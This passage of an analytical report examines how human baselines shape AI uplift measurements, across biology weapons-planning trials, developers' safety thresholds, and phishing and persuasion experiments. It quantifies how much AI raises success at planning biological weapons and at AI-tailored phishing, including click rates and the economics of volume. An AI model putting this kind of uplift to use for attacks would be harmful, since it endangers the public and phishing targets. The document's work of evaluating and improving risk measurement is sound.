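The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. Novices without AI barely improved their scores as they worked, but experts know what to look up and might have used the extra hour better. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how they recruited the experts, so it is hard to judge how strong this baseline was.

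The leads are also uncertain. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 5.5 points higher than the experts, but the novices' score has a margin of error of about 11 points. On the pathogen test they were 10 points ahead, with a margin of about 15. The data support the conclusion that AI brought novices to roughly the level of experts who had less time. This is still remarkable, because novices without AI got one virology question in twenty right.

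Scale AI, where several of the researchers work, says in its summary of the study that AI can sometimes approximate "years of study in biology" in hours. That is true of the test scores, but the study didn't test what participants had learned. Four fifths of the participants with AI asked it directly for answers, and they might have done no better than before if they had then lost access to it.

The study also did not test experts with AI. If AI helps experts as much as it helps novices, both can do more, but the gap between them remains. An employer choosing between a biologist and a beginner would want to compare them when both use AI, because the biologist can use it too.

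### AI alone against the people using it

On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored about half as much as the best model did alone. They could have nearly doubled their score by pasting each question into that model and copying its answer, so the difference measures how much they lost by using the tool badly.

Some of that loss is understandable because participants didn't know which model was best, so the models' average score is a fairer baseline. On the pathogen test, where the paper gives that average, novices with AI matched it almost exactly.

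Checking the AI's work may also have lowered participants' scores. About 83% of participants with AI tried to verify what it told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe when models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. Checking can lower people's scores when they know much less than the model.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, people with AI did better than any model alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on more open-ended questions. The evidence is weak because the set had only 18 questions, so a score of 27.8% is five correct answers. A model with a true success rate of 21% would get at least five right about a third of the time. Some participants had also found questions from this set online, and the researchers stopped using the set early.

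Refusals can distort this baseline as well. On the 13-hour task, two of the four models refused most or all of the requests, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero, which understates what those models could do without safeguards. Refusals seem to have hindered the participants less, since about 90% of them gave no sign in their notes of trouble with safeguards.

For tasks done entirely on a computer, the score of AI alone is a rough guide to what novices could achieve if they used it better. Measured uplift could therefore grow even if the models don't improve, because people could learn when to trust them.

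### Why the laboratory result was different

The baseline explains very little of the contrast with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, because both studies used an internet-only baseline without AI summaries. The models were also largely from the same period. If AI had multiplied the odds of success by 4.16 in the laboratory, about 23% of the AI arm would have completed the core tasks instead of 5%, an uplift well outside the trial's confidence interval.

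The most obvious difference is in the task, since a novice can submit an answer copied from an AI without understanding it but still has to carry out a copied protocol by hand. Hong and colleagues also point out that novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. An unnoticed mistake makes one answer wrong on a test, but it can waste a week in a chain of laboratory steps.

Time may also matter, because eight weeks gave people without AI a chance to work things out slowly, while a 90-minute limit favors whoever finds information fastest. The participants also differed, since half of those in the laboratory trial came from biological fields. The laboratory trial counted completed sequences, which were very rare, while Zhang and colleagues averaged scores over many separate questions.

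Neither study can show how much each of these differences contributed. Researchers could learn more from a trial in which the same people first answer written questions about a technique and then perform it, with or without AI at both stages. Until someone runs such a trial, a large uplift on written questions is weak evidence that there will be a large uplift in the lab.

### A ratio that the control group can change

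AI developers' own biology trials have mostly tested written plans as well. OpenAI's trial with GPT-4 found small, nonsignificant gains, and a red-team study that RAND published in 2024 also found no clear advantage over the internet. Both used models that are long out of date. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a trial of this kind, which evidently leaves out OpenAI's earlier work.

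Anthropic described its trial in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a published report on the model's abilities and risks. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans.

| Group | Mean score | Uplift | Ratio |
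|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | +17 pp | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | +38 pp | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of at least 5, or a difference of at least 80 points, would mean significant additional risk. But the control score was 25%, so even if everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan and scored 100%, the ratio would have been 4 and the difference 75 points, both below the thresholds for significant risk.

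The next table keeps Opus 4's score at 63% and changes only the control group's score.

| Control group's score | Ratio for Opus 4 | Score needed for a ratio of 2.8 | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 | 28% | 10 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 56% | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 70% | 4 |
| 35% | 1.8 | 98% | 2.9 |
| 40% | 1.6 | Impossible | 2.5 |

The same plans written with Opus 4 could have been above the upper threshold, between the two or comfortably below both.

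Chance alone could change the control group's score considerably in groups this small. Anthropic reports the control score as 25% ± 13%. If the 13 points are a standard deviation across nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the control group's average runs from about 15% to 35%. The ratio for Opus 4 would be 4.2 at the low end of that interval and 1.8 at the high end, without counting the uncertainty in Opus 4's own score.

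Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections even though the ratio of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, because it considered the ratio too close to the threshold to rule out dangerous capability. It also noted that every participant's plan contained critical failures, mistakes serious enough to stop the plan from working.

### Counting critical failures

Anthropic moved away from this trial in later system cards. The table of contents for the Claude Opus 4.5 card lists a virology trial but no weapons-acquisition trial. In April 2026, the Claude Mythos Preview card reported a newer version of the virology trial. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult but published procedure. Graders checked for 18 possible critical failures, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable.

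| Condition | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Six other biologists had only the internet and did significantly worse than those with Mythos Preview. The limit of 1.8 doesn't depend on their score, so it avoids the problem with the ratio. It also has a clearer practical meaning, since any one of these failures would make the protocol useless. But the limit measures the quality of the protocols, not how much AI improved them. If biologists could get below 1.8 without AI, those using a model that added nothing could too, so the trial needs its control group to measure uplift.

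The biologists who used Mythos Preview did no better than the model alone, so their training made no visible difference to the written protocol. That training would presumably matter a great deal in the laboratory. Anthropic stresses that even experts would find a perfect protocol hard to carry out.

### Specialists as the baseline

The worry has also shifted from novices towards more capable attackers. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such attackers could hire biologists, so a better baseline for them is the scarce specialist they would otherwise need to recruit, not a novice with a search engine.

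An exercise in the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 came closer to that baseline. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

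That conclusion needs a comparison with teams working without AI, which the exercise didn't include. The results show a small gap between specialists and generalists, but the gap might have been just as small without AI. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but they hadn't tried doing it that way. With only five teams, the graders could also have missed a substantial difference.

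The same card uses experts' ratings in place of a control group. After working with the model, each expert rated its uplift from 0 (no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Such ratings can cover dangerous work that nobody should test in practice, but the baseline is each expert's own idea of what a specialist or a search engine could provide.

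Anthropic also compares AI alone with experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, where it treats the experts' average of 22.1% as the threshold for notable ability. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, about twice the score of the novices with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had also easily exceeded the experts' average, so this baseline no longer helps distinguish between new models.

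## When the control group already uses AI

In the two biology trials, the researchers barred the internet-only arms from using chatbots and AI search summaries, which are now part of the internet for most people. Real attackers face no such rules, and Gressel and colleagues found that scam syndicates already use ChatGPT in their daily work.

A control group without AI can still show how much difference AI makes as a whole, but not how much one more model adds for people who already have several.

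### Cheating, sharing and practice

Paskov and colleagues conducted their 16 interviews in July and August 2025, covering 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. Six of the studies were mainly about biology. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the accounts come mostly from people at universities and independent research institutions.

Several of the problems they described concern the control group. Contamination happens when people in that group use AI against the rules. One interviewee expected far more cheating than in drug trials, because patients who don't receive a drug usually can't get it elsewhere, while anyone online can open a chatbot. The control group can also benefit indirectly if someone in the AI arm shares a chatbot's answers with them, which Paskov and colleagues call spillover. Both problems are more likely in long, realistic trials, which are otherwise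 the best guide to how people would use AI in practice.

The effect of contamination is easy to calculate in a simple case. If AI adds U to every user's chance of success, everyone in the AI arm uses it, and a share c of the control group does too, then

measured uplift = (1 − c) × U

If AI adds 20 percentage points and 30% of the control group cheats by using it, the trial will find an uplift of about 14 points. Detecting the smaller gap would take roughly twice as many participants.

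In Active Site's laboratory trial, 11 of the 76 people in the internet-only arm admitted using AI or gave no answer. Even if all 11 had used it as much as the AI arm did, the trial would still have measured a true uplift of 10 points as about 8.6. AI use in the internet-only arm therefore can't explain why the trial found no gain on its main outcome, unless many of the other 65 lied about not using it.

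Interviewees suggested giving participants restricted laptops or blocking AI sites on the network. They also suggested an amnesty at the end of a study, when participants can admit without penalty that they used AI and researchers can exclude their data.

Excluding control participants who used AI can bias the result. They may be the most determined members of the control group, and the AI arm keeps its own determined members, so the uplift would look too large. It is safer to compare everyone as assigned and divide the difference by (1 − c), where c is the share of the control group that used AI, although this depends on honest answers about who used it. Rewards for success make the problem worse because they encourage the control group to cheat as well as to work hard.

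To address spillover, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends choosing the unit of randomization based on how participants influence one another. In a school, researchers could assign whole classes instead of individual students. This would keep classmates in the same group but require more students.

People's skill with AI also changes. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. A model's measured uplift can therefore grow even if the model doesn't change. Researchers can test participants' AI skills at recruitment, balance the groups by skill, or train everyone first.

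The best choice among these depends on whether the study is about present or future users. Another interviewee complained that people often confuse the two. A trial shows how well people use AI for a task now, but a company deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know how well people will use it after a few years of practice.

### Three baselines for one new model

Researchers can compare a new model against no AI, the models people can already use, or the tools available on a fixed past date.

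The comparison with no AI gives the total effect, including everything earlier models could already do. This effect becomes harder to measure every year, because participants may remember things that chatbots taught them and some of the web pages they find may be AI-written. People who are used to chatbots may also have become worse at searching the web, in which case the trial would partly measure the loss of a familiar tool.

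Comparing a new model with existing ones measures the incremental effect of one more release. The control group can use chatbots in this comparison because that is the condition the researchers want to measure, but they need to know exactly which models the group used. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was working on a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model refused more requests after an update. If both groups use commercial chatbots, an update can change either side of the comparison partway through the trial. Interviewees therefore wanted companies to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study.

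One interviewee pointed out that companies often release products in stages, which gives researchers a cheap experiment. Users who are still waiting for the product form a control group that keeps all its usual tools, so the comparison measures what the new product adds. This could work well for office tasks, but not for biological weapons, because a company must never let its users attempt the outcome being studied.

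Setting the baseline at a fixed date, such as 2021, makes results from different years comparable. But nobody can recreate the internet of 2021 or find participants who have learned nothing since. Researchers would have to reuse old results or ask experts to estimate how people would have performed, and those estimates become harder to check as time passes.

### How small gains add up

In an invented example, researchers test five successive models on the same laboratory task with similar novices. With the tools of 2021, 5% of novices succeed. The success rate without AI then rises slowly to 8%, because people keep posting better videos and guides.

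| Model | Success with the model | Success without AI at the time | Gain over the previous model | Gain over no AI | Gain over 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 5% | +4 pp | +4 pp | +4 pp |
| B | 13% | 6% | +4 pp | +7 pp | +8 pp |
| C | 18% | 6% | +5 pp | +12 pp | +13 pp |
| D | 22% | 7% | +4 pp | +15 pp | +17 pp |
| E | 27% | 8% | +5 pp | +19 pp | +22 pp |

(Model A has no predecessor, so its first gain is over no AI.)

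Suppose the developer applies strict safeguards to any model that adds at least 10 points. None of the five models reaches 10 points if each is compared with the one before, but model C does under either of the other baselines. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the reference point hide a large change in what AI can do.

A lower limit might not help much, because small gains are hard to detect. With 75 people in each group, about as many as in Active Site's trial, a comparison of models D and E would find a significant difference only about one time in ten. An 80% chance of finding one would take about 1,160 people in each group, while comparing model E with no AI would take only about 60. A company could honestly report no significant gain from one model to the next and still end up with a model that more than triples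 novices' success rate.

The three figures for model E suit different decisions. If model D will remain available regardless, withholding model E prevents only a 5-point increase, so the company needs that figure when deciding whether to release it. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on detecting outbreaks should use the 19-point figure, which is the total that AI adds. The 22-point figure is best for checking a limit that a company or regulator set in advance, because the limit doesn't change when new models come out.

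The incremental figure can also mislead when several companies have equally good models. Suppose novices succeed 27% of the time with either of two companies' models, and 22% of the time with the next best model. If one company withdrew its model, novices would switch to the other's, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing. If both withdrew, the success rate would fall by 5 percentage points. A government that can regulate both companies should use this joint figure.

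### The baselines in OpenAI's policies

The choice of baseline increasingly has legal consequences. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that laws in California and New York require companies to report safety evaluations publicly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI said at the time that the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

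The two documents contain several different baselines.

| Ability | Where the threshold appears | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons | Both documents | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Giving only minimal help with such weapons | Governance Framework, lowest tier | Public information or search engines, with no date |
| Removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale hacking | Both documents | Present obstacles, with no date |
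| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Both documents | None, because the threshold is an absolute ability |
| Speeding up AI research | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 |
| Working independently on complex projects | Governance Framework | Expert humans, with or without AI not specified |
| Manipulating people | Governance Framework | None, because there is no threshold |

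The 2021 date also affects which risks OpenAI tracks most closely under its Preparedness Framework. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools but without frontier AI. The framework gives tools available as of 2021 as an example of existing tools. A harm can also count as new if it was previously possible, but only on a smaller scale or at far too high a cost.

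The two lowest tiers for biological and chemical weapons in the Governance Framework can overlap because they use different baselines. A model belongs in the lowest tier if it offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", and in the next one if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. A search engine that shows AI answers may already give novices much of that help. A new model could then add almost nothing to what today's search engines offer but a great deal to what those of 2021 offered, and so qualify for both tiers. OpenAI could remove the overlap by using the 2021 date in both tiers.

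The thresholds based on experts have a different gap. *Principles and Guidelines* criticizes many capability thresholds for referring to human performance without specifying whether the humans have AI. The Governance Framework's middle tier for loss of control describes a model "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on long, complex tasks, and its top tier describes one superior to the best experts on most complex projects. A programmer with AI agents can do far more than one without. If the experts may use the latest model, that model will rarely outperform them by itself, however capable it becomes.

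An absolute threshold avoids these problems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the fourth row of the table. This didn't require a control group, because the question was only whether the model could find and exploit the flaws. But such a result doesn't show how much the model adds to the danger if attackers can already get a similar one.

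OpenAI may soon change its baselines. In August 2026 it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite, prompted by models that are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. A more recent baseline date would be more realistic, but it could leave accumulated risk out of the measurements. In the invented example, moving the date from 2021 to the release of model C would cut model E's gain from 22 points to 9, below the limit of 10, without making the model safer.

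### Persuasion without a threshold

OpenAI's original 2023 framework had thresholds for persuasion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes part of the highest one, which described content that could "convince almost anyone to take action", and describes the level below it as roughly the skill of a "country-wide change agent". That lower level does provide a human baseline, but it would be hard to recruit a control group of people with that skill.

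OpenAI dropped the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion risks did not fit the framework's criteria. It also argued that many of these risks need a response from society as a whole, and pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views.

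Mowshowitz replied that society could not cope with a model at the highest level even if it had prepared for one, and that companies should track risks long before they become problems. Later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support him on tracking. They measured AI's persuasiveness against five classes of people, which shows that a threshold can be set with a human baseline. But the experiments don't show that persuasion could cause harm on the scale OpenAI requires, and most of the measured effect faded within months.

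The Governance Framework brings back "harmful manipulation" as one of its four risk categories, which includes influence operations and election interference. The framework also has a much lower bar for severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it. It believes that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than tests beforehand.

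Unlike tests before release, monitoring can catch people who misuse a model, but measuring uplift still requires a baseline. If OpenAI finds 50 influence operations that use its models, the uplift depends on how many of them would have happened without the models and how many people those would have persuaded.

### Should existing tools count?

The case for comparing a model with existing tools is that a company shouldn't be blamed for what people can already do. If a free chatbot already writes convincing phishing emails, restricting a new model that writes equally good ones would inconvenience honest users and barely slow down criminals. A fixed baseline also becomes less informative once models pass the threshold. Every later model will probably pass it too, so the comparison can't show which of them made things worse.

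The case against including existing AI in the baseline is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Companies can then increase the total risk a little at a time without any of them being responsible for much of it. The comparison also assumes that existing tools will stay available. That is reasonable for open models, since people keep the copies they have downloaded, but a company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers or add safeguards to it. It therefore makes little sense for a company to excuse a new model by pointing to an older one that it could withdraw.

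The Preparedness Framework uses both approaches. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from the tools of 2021, but when its advisers judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the risk from other companies' models. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

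If every company followed the last condition, they could not keep lowering their safeguards below one another's, though their safeguards might settle just above those of the least careful developer. The condition about overall risk protects less well against accumulating risk, because it considers only the risk each model adds. A model far above the 2021 threshold could get weaker safeguards because a competitor's model had already made the world more dangerous.

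Anthropic made a firmer promise about models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of version 3.0 of the company's safety policy, Anthropic committed to protecting these models to at least a level called ASL-3, whatever its competitors do, even if one of them releases a model carelessly. ASL-3 includes security controls and classifiers that guard against misuse.

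Beyond that minimum, Anthropic recommends that developers of sufficiently capable models provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but it makes no unconditional commitment to do this alone. Whether such an argument succeeds depends on the baseline. Five developers could each show that their own model adds little to the risk from the other four, even if the five models together have made a catastrophe much more likely than before any of them existed.

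## How to match the baseline to the question

Researchers can defend several baselines for the same model, so they need a way to choose one before they see the results. They can start with the decision someone will use the result to make, and ask who or what would do the task if the AI weren't available. The answer is usually the right baseline.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers specify and justify the control condition, whether it is no tool, a placebo interface (the same screen with the AI features switched off), a different tool or standard practice. The table lists the baselines for four common questions.

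| Question | Baseline | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Do AI messages have more effect than the ones people receive now? | Current mass messages, sent to comparable people | How much clicks or opinions would change if AI messages replaced the mass ones, but not whether AI writes better than people |
| Can AI replace a specialist? | Skilled humans with the same information and a real incentive to succeed | Whether AI does as well as these specialists at this task, but not how it compares with what most people receive |
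| Does AI increase the number of people who can do something dangerous? | Novices with a search engine | How much AI raises the success rate of similar novices, but not whether they reach the level of experts |
| Does AI argue better under equal conditions? | Skilled humans, with AI held to the same time and message length | Whether AI argues better within those limits, but not how persuasive it is in normal use |

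### What each baseline needs

A comparison with mass messages depends on the quality of those messages, so researchers should take them from recent campaigns and use more than one. A single template may be unusually weak or already familiar to the recipients. Using several also shows how much the choice of template affects the result.

A specialist needs the same information as the AI and a good reason to try. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that people underperform if they have too little time, poor tools or weak incentives. The baseline is then too low, and the AI looks more dangerous than it is. If researchers put little effort into getting the best out of the AI, it looks less dangerous than it is.

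A criminal might replace a specialist with an AI that gets a slightly lower click rate if the AI costs only a few cents. Researchers can therefore use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the AI is worse by more than a margin they set in advance. If the specialist's click rate is 24% and the margin is 10 points, about 225 emails per group would give an 80% chance of showing that an equally good AI is within the margin.

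Novices are harder to define. Researchers can't recruit terrorists for a trial, so they have to decide which of terrorists' characteristics matter and find people who share them. Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that organizations sometimes use their own employees or people with security clearance. AI company employees may have more technical skill than many attackers, and people with clearance may know more about the subject. Real attackers may also be very determined, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying participants bonuses for reaching milestones as well as an hourly rate. If participants need training in using AI, both the AI group and the control group should get it, because it might also teach them some biology.

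The outcome measured matters here as much as the baseline. To find out whether AI increases the number of capable people, researchers need to count how many achieve a working result. The average score can rise a lot even if no one does. In Anthropic's trial, Claude greatly improved the weapons plans, but every plan still contained critical failures.

To compare AI and humans under equal conditions, researchers have to decide what to equalize. Hackenburg and colleagues matched the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, which removed its lead. They didn't equalize knowledge, so the tie doesn't show that the AI would argue as well as a debater who had the same facts.

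### When AI replaces a mixture of methods

An attacker who switches to AI might stop sending mass emails, stop using a specialist, or do some of each. To estimate the overall effect, researchers can weight each method by the share of AI messages that take its place:

mixed baseline = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

Each w is the share of AI messages that replace a particular method, and each r is that method's success rate. The shares add up to 1.

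The Braunschweig phishing study provides the rates. Suppose 95% of the AI emails replace generic emails written by a person (a click rate of 4.1%) and 5% replace emails tailored by a specialist (24.2%). The mixed baseline is

0.95 × 4.1% + 0.05 × 24.2% ≈ 5.1%

The tailored AI emails had a published click rate of 10.0%, so the switch would add 4.9 percentage points and roughly double the clicks. This result changes quickly as the specialist's share grows.

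| Share of AI emails that replace a specialist's | Mixed baseline | Uplift from AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1% | +5.9 pp | 2.4 |
| 5% | 5.1% | +4.9 pp | 2.0 |
| 20% | 8.1% | +1.9 pp | 1.2 |
| 40% | 12.1% | −2.1 pp | 0.8 |
| 100% | 24.2% | −14.2 pp | 0.4 |

The uplift is zero when the share is

(10.0 − 4.1) ÷ (24.2 − 4.1) ≈ 29%

Above 29%, switching to AI lowers clicks per message. This break-even point is a rough estimate because the specialist got only 24 clicks. The 95% confidence interval for the specialist's click rate runs from about 17% to 34%, which puts the break-even point between 20% and 46%.

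The comparison is fairer among people with public profiles, where the rates are 10.4% for AI and 5.9% for generic emails. In this group, the ratio for the 95-to-5 mixture falls from 2.0 to about 1.5, and the break-even point falls to about 25%.

### Where the weights come from

A phishing experiment can measure click rates but not how often attackers use each method. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate from Barracuda Networks, which sells email security, that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails. If AI replaced the methods in those proportions, the mixed baseline would be almost identical to the click rate for generic phishing.

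But Barracuda also links spear phishing to 66% of data breaches. If both figures are right, each spear phishing email leads to at least 1,900 times as many breaches as an ordinary phishing email. The difference in click rates at Braunschweig, 24.2% against 4.1%, would explain only a factor of six. The rest presumably comes from differences in whom attackers target, how many emails get past filters and what happens after the click. An organization mainly worried about breaches would therefore need the breach rate for each method, because click rates are a poor substitute.

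The calculation also assumes that the attacker replaces the specialist. A sensible attacker might keep the specialist and use AI to replace only the generic emails. If specialists wrote 40% of the emails, replacing everything with AI would lower the click rate from 12.1% to 10.0%, but replacing only the generic emails would raise it to 15.7%. Clicks per message are therefore likely to fall only if the attacker wants to save the specialist's time or can't find a specialist.

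### Volume

The number of clicks also depends on how many messages the attacker sends:

expected clicks = number of messages × click rate

In the 95-to-5 mixture, 1,000 emails get about 51 clicks. A thousand AI emails get 100 clicks, and 5,000 get 500, nearly ten times as many as the mixture.

An attacker can make up for the specialist's much higher click rate by sending more AI emails. On average, 2.4 AI emails, which cost about 7 cents, get as many clicks as one email from the specialist.

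Messages that would not have been sent without AI don't replace anything, so the mixed baseline can include them as a method with a success rate of zero. This applies to persuasion too. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points and AI by about 12.8, measured right after the conversation. Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to ten voters, and canvassers would have reached only one of them. The baseline is then about 0.7 points per voter instead of 6.9, and the AI's uplift is about 12 points instead of 6. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a message's reach can matter more for mass persuasion than its persuasiveness.

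But an attacker who targets a single organization soon runs out of addresses. Czybik and colleagues also point out that filters can catch a campaign once a pattern emerges, such as repeated sender names. So a click rate from a few thousand emails might not hold for a few million.

Benefits, too, depend on what AI replaces. A chatbot that makes some false claims could still leave voters better informed if they would otherwise have seen misleading advertisements. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so, so whether a chatbot leaves voters better informed may depend on the model.

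### What to report about the humans

Readers can't judge how strong a baseline was from labels such as "expert" and "novice". STREAM requires a report with a human baseline to give at least the number of people, their qualifications and results, and the time and resources they were allowed. To meet the standard in full, the report must also cover recruitment, incentives, statistical uncertainty, the time people actually spent and any important differences between the human and AI versions of the test. All this has to be in the report itself, even if another organization tested the humans.

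McCaslin and colleagues base much of this on the 2025 paper on human baselines by Wei and colleagues. They cite its complaint that some reports describe a model as above the human average without saying how skilled the humans were, its advice to calculate the sample size in advance, and its warning that a shortened test for humans may not be comparable with the AI's.

STREAM mainly covers benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions, and gives only preliminary advice on uplift trials. Studies of persuasion and deception also need to report how people prepared and how they communicated.

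| Detail | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Qualifications, and experience of this particular task | Canvassers with thousands of conversations behind them did no better by text than selected crowd workers |
| Selection | How researchers found people and whom they excluded | All eight political consultants in one study were Democrats, but half their messages argued for right-leaning positions |
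| Pay | Basic pay, bonuses and what earns a bonus | A small prize for the best few gives everyone else little reason to try |
| Preparation | Notice, paid research and practice | Preparation for the debates with AI ranged from none to six weeks' notice and 25 practice conversations |
| Tools | Internet, AI, saved text, and any information the AI had | The experts in the Harvard phishing experiment wrote without the AI's profiles of the recipients |
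| Medium | Text, voice, video or in person, with limits on time and length | A canvasser can't use tone of voice in a text chat |
| Sample size | The number of humans and the number of attempts by each | One specialist wrote all 100 tailored emails at Braunschweig |

A study should report both the number of writers and the number of emails each one wrote. We would learn more about the profession from ten specialists writing ten emails each than from one specialist writing a hundred, though we would learn hardly anything about each person.

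The table's details would take up a page at most, but many reports leave them out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The developers provided many of the details inconsistently, and some were missing from every report.

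Withholding details of a study's methods is sometimes justified. Paskov and colleagues note that published uplift studies often do this for safety reasons. STREAM allows developers to give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body instead. But safety doesn't justify omitting details such as the control group's hourly pay, which is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

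### A template for the claim

*Principles and Guidelines* also offers a template for stating a result. In slightly different words, it is:

> Among *these people* doing *this task*, access to *this AI* changed *this outcome* by *this much (with a confidence interval)* compared with *this baseline* over *this period*. Applying the result beyond *these conditions* would need more evidence.

The baseline in Active Site's laboratory trial suits the question of whether AI helps novices more than the internet alone. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted three core tasks in a biology laboratory, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and the others with the internet but no AI. The share who completed all three tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI access (95% confidence interval for the difference, −9.9 to 6.9). Applying this result to newer models or other kinds of participants would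 need more evidence.

The template is for assistance comparisons but needs only a small change for replacement comparisons. For example, in a two-week campaign among TU Braunschweig employees who had public profiles and knew a phishing exercise was coming, emails tailored by small open models got a click rate 4.5 percentage points higher than generic emails (95% confidence interval about 2 to 7). If the baseline is a human specialist, the sentence should also include who the specialist was and how long each email took.

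According to *Principles and Guidelines*, a claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond the evidence. One headline claims that people fall for AI phishing emails 4.5 times more often than for "human ones". To fit the template, it would have to name a generic email as the baseline.

But a claim can fit the template and still be wrong. "AI nearly tripled the click rate compared with generic emails" names its baseline correctly, but most of those generic emails went to a different group of people. The template makes a claim's scope clear, but readers still have to check whether the comparison was fair. *Principles and Guidelines* also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its framework improves studies.

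### Is the strongest human always the right test?

There is a reasonable case for using only the strongest human available as the baseline. An AI that beats champion debaters would presumably beat ordinary people too, so one difficult comparison could replace several easy ones. It would also protect researchers from accusations of picking weak opponents. This is the right test for a claim that AI exceeds human ability.

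The argument works only if the AI beats the strongest human. An AI that loses to that person might still beat everyone else. For example, a security team that saw only the comparison with the Braunschweig specialist might wrongly conclude that AI posed little danger to staff who now receive only generic phishing. Similarly, a model that performs worse than a virologist may still be very useful to a novice.

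The strongest human is also hard to identify. Suppose 20 equally skilled specialists each send 25 emails, with a true click rate of 24%. The best of them would typically get about 40% through luck alone. Using that result as the baseline would compare the AI with a level that none of the specialists could maintain. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best people on one set of results and measuring them on another. Hackenburg and colleagues did this by inviting the top performers from their persuasion tournament to take part in a separate experiment.

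### Do several baselines cost too much?

Some baselines are much more expensive to add than others. In the Braunschweig study, one researcher prepared the tailored human emails in less than 12 hours, and without them the study couldn't have shown that AI fell far short of a specialist. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, so a third group of the same size as the other two could have added more than $900,000 if costs rose in proportion. Expense is therefore a weak objection to another baseline in most phishing and persuasion studies, but a serious one in laboratory trials.

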